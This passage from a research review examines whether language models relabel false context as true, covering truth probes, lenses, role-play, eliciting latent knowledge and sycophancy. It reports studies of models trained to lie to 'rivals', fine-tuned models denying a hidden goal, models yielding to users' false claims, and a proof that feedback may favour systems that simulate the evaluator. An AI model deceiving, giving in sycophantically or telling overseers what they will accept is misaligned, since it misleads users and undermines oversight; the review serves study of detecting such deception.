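| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training | 0.013 | 0.010 |

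The ordinary model evidently registers that a statement in its prompt is false, even though its answers sometimes agree with the statement. This is evidence against the idea that a false claim's presence in the prompt is enough to make the model relabel it as true. In the trained model, this signal is almost gone. Sutradhar and Roger got the same result when they fitted a new lens to the trained model, so the loss doesn't seem to be explained by training having changed the activations so that the old lens no longer fitted them.

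The stored facts seem to have survived the training. The researchers chose a learning rate low enough that, without the tag, the model believed the false facts no more often than before. With the same weights, the model could give the true answer in one prompt and build on the false one in another, and the lens detected no sign of doubt.

It is less clear what happens to the true answer while the tag is present. The lens measurement counted words for falsehood but not "Ottawa", so the model may have retrieved the capital without marking the false claim as wrong. The absence of words for falsehood is also an imperfect measure of belief. After a user twice told the trained model that it was mistaken, it still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But the lens reading predicted which facts it would hold to no better than chance (AUROC 0.47).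 The prediction improved (0.79) after further training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag.

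## Truth probes in misleading conversations and role-play

A truth probe is the obvious tool for detecting relabelling because it tests for a general marker of truth, whereas the logit lens and the Jacobian lens test for particular words. In 2026, two research groups used truth probes to test whether a model that starts asserting falsehoods also starts to represent them as true, and their results seem to conflict. Lampinen and colleagues found that the marker can reverse over a conversation with Gemma 3 27B. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that it hardly changes when Llama 3.3 70B plays a historical figure.

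### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe on yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The right answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart. To see how Gemma represented both answers, the researchers gave it each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer word.

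They first fitted a direction on questions with no preceding conversation. They then told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and they added two examples, one of which said that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. These three exchanges were enough to make wrong answers to new questions score higher on the direction than right ones. The direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

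They therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labelling the answers by the facts in both. Gemma's answers were right only 11.8% of the time on opposite day, so a direction that works in both settings can't simply follow what Gemma would answer. Including opposite-day questions guards against that one kind of misleading context, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction tracks truth in every other setting.

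To summarise the results, they used a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

Suppose there are two questions, and the margin is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, summed over both. At first, the right and wrong answers score 3 and −2 on the first question and 1 and −1 on the second, so the margin is 5 + 2 = 7. After a conversation, they score −1 and 2 on the first question and 1 and 0 on the second, so the margin is −3 + 1 = −2. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall, though not necessarily on every question. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the margin unchanged, which is useful because a long conversation can shift all the scores together.

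### Conversations that reverse the marker

In the main tests, Lampinen and colleagues replayed two scripts as if Gemma had written the model's lines. One was the conversation about consciousness, taken from earlier research. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness script | After chakras script |
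|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

In both scripts, the probe's margin was negative only for questions about the topic of the conversation. This makes it less likely that the margin turned negative simply because the long script pushed the activations outside the range on which the researchers fitted the probe. In that case, the probe should have failed on general facts too.

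The reversal doesn't depend on the replay. The researchers got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation live, keeping the user's lines as close to the original as they could. They also found the reversal in nearly every layer where they could decode truth, starting about a third of the way through the network. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed it too, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

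How the marker moves depends on the part the model plays. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the marker swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even though Gemma was again supposed to have written them. A story about a civilisation inside the sun left the marker almost unchanged. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

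The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras script, in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin shifted considerably back towards the right answers but didn't become positive.

Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign that Gemma was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge hadn't changed. This interpretation is compatible with relabelling, which only requires the marker to move during a run. But if a change of role can move the marker back within a turn, the change is much less stable than the word "belief" suggests.

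The evidence that the marker affects Gemma's answers is weaker. The main readings came after the answer word, too late to influence it. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted a direction just before the answer and pushed Gemma's activations along it. With no conversation, this made "yes" more likely. The same push still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness script, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras script.

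### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because both sets of claims are false, a difference between them should reflect the persona.

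The researchers gave the model a persona in several ways. One system prompt described the person's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. Another prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without naming the person. The researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300 answers in character, and tried a more elaborate form of character training. With the system prompt, Llama answered questions about its identity in character every time, and with 32 biographical answers it did so about half the time.

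The probe came from 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. The researchers read its score at the last token of each claim, which they placed in a user's message. They then put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

An ordinary falsehood therefore scores about 0 and an ordinary truth about 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a persona raised the score of claims the persona believed by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that people of the era accepted. The more elaborate character training raised the score of the persona's beliefs by 0.124.

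A much larger shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. After the researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice, scores for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28, while scores for ordinary false facts rose by 0.01. These claims differed from the personas' beliefs, so the comparison with 0.05 isn't exact, but this result shows that the method can detect a substantial shift.

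The models' behaviour fits the probe readings. The researchers had each model assert a claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. The persona-tuned Llama models stood by the believed falsehoods 14.2% of the time, but by the era's true claims 64.9% of the time. The misaligned model stood by its falsehoods 56% of the time.

These figures come from models with changed weights, however. The persona prompts and the biographical answers are more relevant to what a prompt can do, and their results are less clear-cut than Sturgeon and colleagues' summary that "role-play is shallow".

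### The protection gap

For the prompts, the main result is a contrast between the two kinds of falsehood:

protection gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for other falsehoods

At layer 30 of Llama, for example, the persona prompt lowered raw scores by 0.91 for falsehoods the persona believed and by 1.88 for other falsehoods, a gap of 0.97. It also lowered the scores of true claims, by 1.61 for those that people of the era accepted. The general drop means little, because formatting a text as a chat also shifts the scores, but we still need to explain why scores fell least for the falsehoods the persona believed.

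Layer 30 is a poor place to measure this because the probe there does no better than chance at telling true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe's AUROC is 0.92, the gap was still 0.86 and was positive for all 15 personas. So a prompt that doesn't mention the aether can still make the probe score claims about it as slightly less false than other falsehoods.

The gap between believed falsehoods and other falsehoods appears to be small compared with the distance between true and false. In Llama, the two kinds of falsehood still scored close together. In Qwen 3 8B, the gap under the persona prompt was only 0.033 on the calibrated scale, and it was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

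The truth probe is unlikely to have been simply picking up what the persona would say. The researchers fitted a second probe to tell believed falsehoods from other falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The gap also seems to depend on the particular persona, at least in Qwen, where the biographical answers produced a positive gap when they described the right person but not when the researchers took them from other people's lives.

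The persona prompt seems to shift the marker slightly towards the persona's beliefs without reversing it. A full relabelling would also lower the marker for truths the persona rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before it. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant drop of this kind with prompts, but they measured it at layer 30, which is unreliable.

### How far context turns the truth direction

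A nudge and a reversal could be different amounts of the same change. Adarsh and colleagues measured that change as an angle. For each statement, they wrote one prompt telling the model to support it and another telling it to refute it, each with and without a relevant passage. They took the activations just before the model's reply and subtracted those for the false reply from those for the true one. The result is the statement's truth vector. The angle between the vectors with and without the passage is

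θ = arccos [(v_with · v_without) / (|v_with| × |v_without|)]

Imagine a probe that points exactly along the old truth vector. After the vector has turned by θ, the probe sees a separation between true and false of

|v_with| × cos θ

If a statement's truth vector turns by 60° without changing length, the separation the probe measures is halved. At 90° the separation disappears, and beyond 90° the probe ranks false above true, even though the distance between them hasn't changed. This is only a rough guide, because real probes don't point exactly along one statement's truth vector.

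The angle went through three phases in all four models, which had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. This is probably not very informative about truth, since probes do poorly in those layers. The angle then shrank, reaching its minimum around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. In the later layers it mostly stayed level, but in three models it grew again when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, and also on a set of political fact-checks.

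To test whether the passage's content mattered, Adarsh and colleagues replaced the passage with random text or an unrelated one. At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than the replacements did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it no further than the replacements, within the margin of error, and sometimes less. In the smallest model, contradictory passages turned the vector only 2 to 5 degrees further than the replacements did.

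The truth direction turns furthest when the context is misleading, which is a problem for probes fitted on plain statements and read in a late layer. The model may still retain the distinction between true and false, since in Llama the true and false versions were further apart with a contradictory passage than without one.

However, the prompts told the model which side to take, so the vectors produced by subtracting one set of activations from the other capture the difference between "support" and "refute" as well as truth. The angle was also only weakly related to how much the passage changed the probabilities of "True" and "False", so a large angle doesn't imply that the model changed its answer.

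Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found better evidence that models use truth directions when they process context. When they moved the representation of a premise along the truth direction, the representation of the statement that followed moved too. This suggests that the direction helps carry information from the context to later statements. But the probes also reacted to sentences that should have made no difference to whether a statement was true.

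### Sticking to an answer

A probe's score can also rise when a model answers the same question again. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, and kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and it gave another wrong answer, the probe's correctness score rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model had received no new evidence.

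Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. If so, the model's own lines in a misleading script could shift a truth probe just by committing the model to an answer. This would explain why Gemma's marker moved so little after the stories, since writing a story doesn't commit the writer to its claims.

But not all of the results fit this account. When a user talked Qwen out of a correct answer, the score fell, and when the user supplied the correct answer and Qwen accepted it, the score rose. A probe that tracked truth would also show this pattern. So in the case most like Canberra and Sydney, the probe did not start marking the false answer as true after Qwen adopted it. The rise for repeated errors also did not appear on new questions in four of the other models, although Llama-3-8B did show it.

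Tran also cites work by Sarkar and colleagues on two language models that collaborate through dialogue, where one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true. So this representation can shift even when the model doesn't make the claim itself.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the topic. The margin reversed both for questions about whether a language model is conscious and for questions about chakras. A conversation might reasonably change the answer about consciousness, since nobody can say for certain whether a language model is conscious, but the questions about chakras have clearer answers.

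A narrower version of this explanation is harder to dismiss. After a long script, the "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" may mean the character in the script, who does claim to have experiences. Results also worsened more for questions about identity than for general facts after the chakras script. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided this ambiguity because none of their claims used the first person.

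The two groups also read the activations at different points. Lampinen and colleagues read them at "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where it would matter most which answer suits the role. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a claim in the user's message. Sutradhar and Roger also read at the end of a statement in the prompt when they used the Jacobian lens and found words such as "false" in an ordinary Qwen model. But when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the claims into the model's reply, their results barely changed. So it can't matter much whether a claim is in the user's turn or the model's, though answering a question may still differ from stating a claim.

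The difference is less likely to come from how each group fitted its probe. Gemma's margin reversed whether or not the fitting data included opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. It showed similar reversals, although after a long conversation it often failed on general facts too.

Still, the choice of fitting data can matter a great deal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the persona study. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than guessing, on statements that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. They scored similarly on answers that the model had changed to match a user's opinion.

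When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on all of them. This suggests that when the model changed its answer, its activations still distinguished giving in from answering honestly. The pretend-dishonesty data are harder to interpret because the prompt asked for false statements, so the researchers labeled true ones as lies. The combined probe therefore had to learn a marker that switches with the instruction, rather than one that tracks literal truth everywhere.

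The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the poor scores show that a prompt can make a truth probe fail in Llama 3.3 70B as well. The difference in size is also an unlikely explanation. Larger models changed more within the Gemma family, so one would expect Llama 3.3 70B to change at least as much as Gemma 3 27B.

I think the framing is the most likely cause, probably together with the point of reading. In the scripts, the model itself makes the relevant claims over several turns. A Darwin prompt never mentions the aether, so the model has to infer what Darwin would have thought of it. The prompt also makes it plain that the model is playing a character, and the weak effect of the stories suggests that a clear pretence protects the marker. That protection can't be complete, because opposite day and the request to be dishonest are clear pretences too. But both require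 the model to say false things in general, whereas a Darwin prompt calls for sincere answers from someone who was wrong about some things.

The existing results can't separate the framing from the point of reading, because each group tested mainly one combination:

| Framing | Read at the end of a claim | Read at a yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Small nudge (Llama, Qwen) | Not tested |
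| Long conversation | Not tested | Reversal (Gemma) |

Researchers could fill in the two empty cells by testing the same claims in both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The claims should have settled answers and shouldn't be about the model, and each should be paired with its negation so that researchers can calculate a margin in every case. Using a single probe fitted on both plain statements and yes/no answers would remove the remaining difference in method.

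The most informative test would be to read the probe at the end of a claim in a long conversation. Suppose Gemma has spent ten turns defending the aether, and a user's message then states only that the aether transmits light waves. If the statement now scores above its negation, the marker has moved even where the model has no answer to give, which would be strong evidence for relabelling. If the reversal appears only at "Yes" and "No", the probe is more likely tracking which answer fits the conversation. Even a reversal at the bare statement wouldn't show that the model had lost the truth, because true and false statements would still be distinguishable, with their scores reversed.

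## Eliciting latent knowledge when the context cannot be trusted

Reversals during a conversation matter most to an overseer who wants to use a truth probe on questions that nobody can check. The general problem is how to train a system to report what it knows when its trainers can only reward answers that look right to them. It got its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

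### The tampered camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage accurately, the network must in some sense represent what really happens in the room.

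One remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the network has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two give different answers only when the footage would fool a person. If the trainers make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces those mistakes.

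One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ.

A false document in a prompt is like the tampered camera. Someone who saw only the document would believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a human simulator would say Sydney. A direct translator would report whatever the model had worked out. Because researchers know the right answer, misleading context is a convenient test for elicitation methods. A method could pass this test and still fail on facts that people can't check. If it fails the test, the method may be bad, or the model may not have retrieved Canberra in that run, leaving nothing to elicit.

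### Looking for truth without labels

An early attempt did without human answers altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart. It then looks for a probe that gives each version a probability of being true and keeps this quantity small:

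loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to every answer is perfectly consistent, but its loss is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested whether this survives a misleading prompt by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that context can change a model's output and still leave the correct answer readable by a probe. The evidence is thin, though, because the prefix didn't mislead most of the six models in the study. The method also sorts answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. For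 simplicity, the researchers scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Properties other than truth are also consistent under negation. For example, if a prompt includes the opinion of a character called Alice, "Alice agrees" and "Alice disagrees" can't both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that when researchers added such an opinion to prompts about reviews, a method that relies on this consistency could learn to detect Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A user's claim that Australia's capital is Sydney adds the same kind of distraction.

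### The "Bob" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

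The researchers fitted probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. Probes in the middle layers were the most reliable. Those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer.

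These models are a weaker test of misleading context than they may seem. Their errors come from training, and the prompt contains only the trigger "Bob", with no false information or argument for the wrong sum. Some of the datasets also asked what Bob believes, such as whether he thinks a given city is a capital, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken answer is arguably correct. The study shows that a model can learn to give wrong answers in one context while a linear probe can still find the right ones, but it can't show how a persuasive false claim affects a model without such training.

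In one of the sets, which was similar to the Sydney case, Bob mistook the largest city in a region for its capital. But the models barely learned this mistake, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left almost no gap to recover.

Mallen and colleagues also noticed an ambiguity in their method. On Alice's prompts, the model gives the right answer, so a probe fitted to those prompts might have learned to detect either the right answer or the model's answer.

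### Allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolated this ambiguity in a small game. A system prompt states a secret, such as that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt gives a new code for them each time (say, L for 0 and K for 1), so a probe can't succeed by learning that a particular letter means 1.

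In ally trials, the secret and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. If we fit a truth probe on these trials only, we get the same probe as if we had fit it for the prescribed answer, because the activations and labels are identical. High accuracy on new ally trials doesn't show which of the two the probe tracks, since the labels agree there as well. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

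On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. This fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related, whatever the model is doing inside. Take four rival trials with invented scores from a probe fitted on allies:

| Rival trial | Secret | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To score the probe as a detector of the secret, we compare A and B, where the secret is 1, with C and D, where it is 0. That makes four pairs. The trial with secret 1 has the higher score in only one of them (B against C), so the AUROC is 0.25. To score the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer, we compare the same four pairs, but now C and D ought to win. They do so in three, which gives 0.75. Every pair counts for exactly one of the two labels, and a tie counts half for each, so

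AUROC for the secret + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

If a truth probe scores far below chance on rivals, it follows arithmetically that it is an excellent probe for the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals a false answer in every test. At the last layer, the probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with the secret as the label for both, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had to fit the secret on both ally and rival trials, so it isn't just the first with its sign reversed. But it also had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals, so the comparison shows that the secret was still readable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two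 labels.

A probe fitted on allies doesn't always invert. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the secret was. Their answers to rivals were false about half the time, but the ally probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret. In the inverting models, the ally probe could also read the secret at earlier layers, much as the probes for the "Bob" models worked best in the middle layers.

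The same worry applies to truth probes in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day to guard against one form of it, but in a long script a probe could still track something other than truth, such as what the character would say.

### One probe or many

Researchers who compare several prompts must also decide whether to fit a new probe for each prompt or reuse one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without any extra training, 15 different instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe using one instruction and kept it frozen, and also fitted a new probe on ally trials for each of the other 14.

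The fresh probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions reversed the model's representation of the secret. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, both probes got every held-out ally trial right, but on the same rival trials the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both were tested on the same activations from the same model, so the whole difference came from the probe.

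A frozen probe isn't always better than a newly fitted one. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the secret, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while probes fitted on the new version reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the information now lies in another direction, and a new probe can succeed or fail because it has learned something else. Reporting both results at least shows which comparisons depend on the choice of probe.

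### A copy of the prompt

The main limit of the ally and rival game is that the system prompt states the secret. A probe that recovers it at the last layer may only be detecting a copy carried forward from the prompt, rather than knowledge stored in the weights or something the model has worked out.

Jayabahu checked this with prompts that give only the facts needed to infer the secret. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the secret is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The answer is 0, but no single word of the prompt states it. In Gemma, a probe fitted on both kinds of user did no better than chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated secret by layer 4. The model must therefore have computed something in between. But this Gemma was following an instruction to deceive, and in one of the two runs it deceived rivals only about half the time. Three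 attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred secret failed.

In the game, the prompt contains the truth and the model answers falsely, whereas in the Canberra case the user claims that the capital is Sydney, and the truth has to come from the weights. A direction that recovers facts from the prompt could therefore report Sydney. The result of 1.000 is good evidence that a low AUROC needn't mean lost information, but it doesn't show that a probe can recover knowledge stored in the weights when the context contradicts it.

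### Reading the output probabilities first

A probe may also be unnecessary, because the model's output probabilities may already show the right answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and half contained a single change that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

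A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. This does not show that the model hid the answers, because the difference between its own logits for "YES" and "NO" already reached 0.887. If this difference is, for example, 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one, the model answers "YES" to both because both numbers are positive, even though the valid conclusion scores higher. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by shifting the logits so that they centred on zero.

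Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information. If the logits rank the cases well, the answer is merely miscalibrated. If only a probe ranks them well, the knowledge is concealed in a stronger sense. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the knowledge. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits had shrunk to less than 0.01. The advantage was larger in a maze task that the smallest model could partly do, where the logits scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

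These models were not being misled, and a false claim is probably harder to correct for. The small model leaned towards "YES" on every question, so a single shift of the threshold could correct this, but a user's claim can favour "yes" on one question and "no" on the next. Output probabilities can also reverse, as probes can. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the words with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's logits had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, and shifting the threshold cannot fix that. Still, anyone who claims that a misled model conceals "Canberra" should first check how probable that word was in its output.

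### When the context counts as belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger scale, with 163,016 labelled transcripts. They wanted to catch knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them false. That requires a definition of belief, and theirs has three parts. A model believes something if any one of these holds:

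1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has used.
2. The model says it with high probability once one removes whatever in the prompt was pushing it to say the opposite.
3. The model did well in training that required it to take the statement as true.

The first part makes labelling easy. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user that it passed, the transcript alone is enough to show that the model's statement is false, whichever model wrote it. Nearly all of the training data consists of cases like this or rests on well-known facts.

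The definition gives strange results when the context contains false information. If a document names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model believes this under the first part of the definition, but believes the capital is Canberra under the third part and usually the second. Whichever city it names, its answer counts as a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. But a probe trained mainly on conflicts with the context could learn to treat agreement with the context as honesty. It would then fail to flag a model that repeats a planted document, and might flag one that contradicts it.

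It is uncertain how likely this is, because the probes also worked where the transcript doesn't show whether the model is being honest. In one case, two fine-tuned models both denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them did have it. A probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, although the conversations looked alike. This case is similar to the two vault situations with identical footage.

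Another test, closer to misleading context, used only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a hint that sometimes led the model to change its answer. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, a probe detected the changed answers almost perfectly, but so did the model's own logits when the researchers asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The changed answers all followed the hint, so a detector could identify them from that match alone, without any information about which answer was right.

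If a model has come to believe a misleading document, it makes an honest mistake when it repeats the document's false claims. Even a perfect detector of statements the model knows to be false would miss this mistake. Catching it requires another check, such as a detector of injected text or a second source.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. Similarly, a language model that has really revised its view after reading a false document about Australia's capital would honestly answer Sydney. Solving the elicitation problem would not recover the correct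 answer, Canberra.

They then ask whether feedback on answers can guarantee honesty. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is never wrong during training but would be wrong in some situation that training doesn't include. Consider two goals:

- Goal 1: give the answer that is most probably true.
- Goal 2: give the answer that the evaluator will accept.

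Throughout training, the two goals lead to the same answers and earn the same reward, so the feedback favours neither. A system that has learned the second goal is just as capable as one that has learned the first. Outside training, the two goals can lead to different answers. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge then jams and always shows no wind. Once a system with the first goal learns of the fault, it works out the wind from the other measurements. A system with the second goal answers "no wind" if the evaluator trusts the gauge.

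Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method has no preference among equally capable systems, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, which is a more general form of the human simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, then under some further technical conditions every fully capable system is dishonest, because dishonesty earns more reward.

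The first theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that the bad outcome can happen but does not estimate how often. It applies to methods that judge only a system's behaviour and favour neither of the two goals. In practice, training might favour the honest goal, for instance because it is simpler to learn, though nobody has shown this. The proof also does not rule out using feedback based on a system's internal activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction. The framework assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the real problem may be harder in that respect.

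Probes face this difficulty even though they read activations. The ally probe in Jayabahu's game has the same problem as the reporter in the vault, because two targets agree on all the training cases and the training data can't distinguish them. Adding cases where the targets disagree solves this when the experimenters know the answer, as with a secret they set themselves or the capital of Australia. It doesn't help with questions that nobody can label, which are the ones elicitation is meant to answer. For those, one has to hope that a probe fitted on known falsehoods still works.

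### Fitting and checking a probe

For a model that may have read something false, these results suggest the following practice.

1. Make truth disagree with every rival label in the fitting data. A yes/no question can have a true answer of yes or no, a user who claims yes or no, and an instruction that calls for yes or no. Using all eight combinations equally often means that none of the three predicts another. Varying the letters or words that stand for the answers removes a third rival.
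2. Label the untrusted contexts, and don't merely include them. When Mallen and colleagues fitted contrast-consistent search on all of their prompts without labels, the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.
3. Keep at least one kind of misleading context out of the fit and test on it. New examples of the same kind can't reveal an ambiguity that the fitting data share.
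4. Show the results for every layer. If one layer must stand for the rest, choose it on data that play no part in the test, since a probe can read the truth in the middle of a network and the expected answer at the end.
5. When comparing prompts, report a frozen probe next to the refitted ones.
6. Compare the probe with the model's output probabilities and with a simple classifier that sees only the text. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write its own conclusions, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probes did.
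7. Split the model's error rate by the true answer. A model that gives every rival the same value looks like one that lies half the time.
8. Treat an AUROC well below 0.5 as information, and look for the label that the probe is following.
9. Intervene before claiming that the model uses what the probe reads. Jayabahu pushed the trained Gemma's activations along the direction that had ranked the secrets perfectly, and at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals became truthful.

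## Sycophancy: interventions that test whether the model knows better

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may detect the error and agree anyway, which would be a case of override, or it may treat the user's claim as evidence and revise its answer. In the first case, developers could try to strengthen the existing error signal, but in the second they need to change how much weight the model gives to an unsupported claim.

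Models vary widely in how often they accept a user's false claim. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) showed models a student's correct solution to a statics exercise, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of the errors came from models that couldn't solve the exercise. But even on exercises they had solved without pressure, the three open models accepted the student's false claim 34.6% of the time.

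### Heads that respond to a wrong answer

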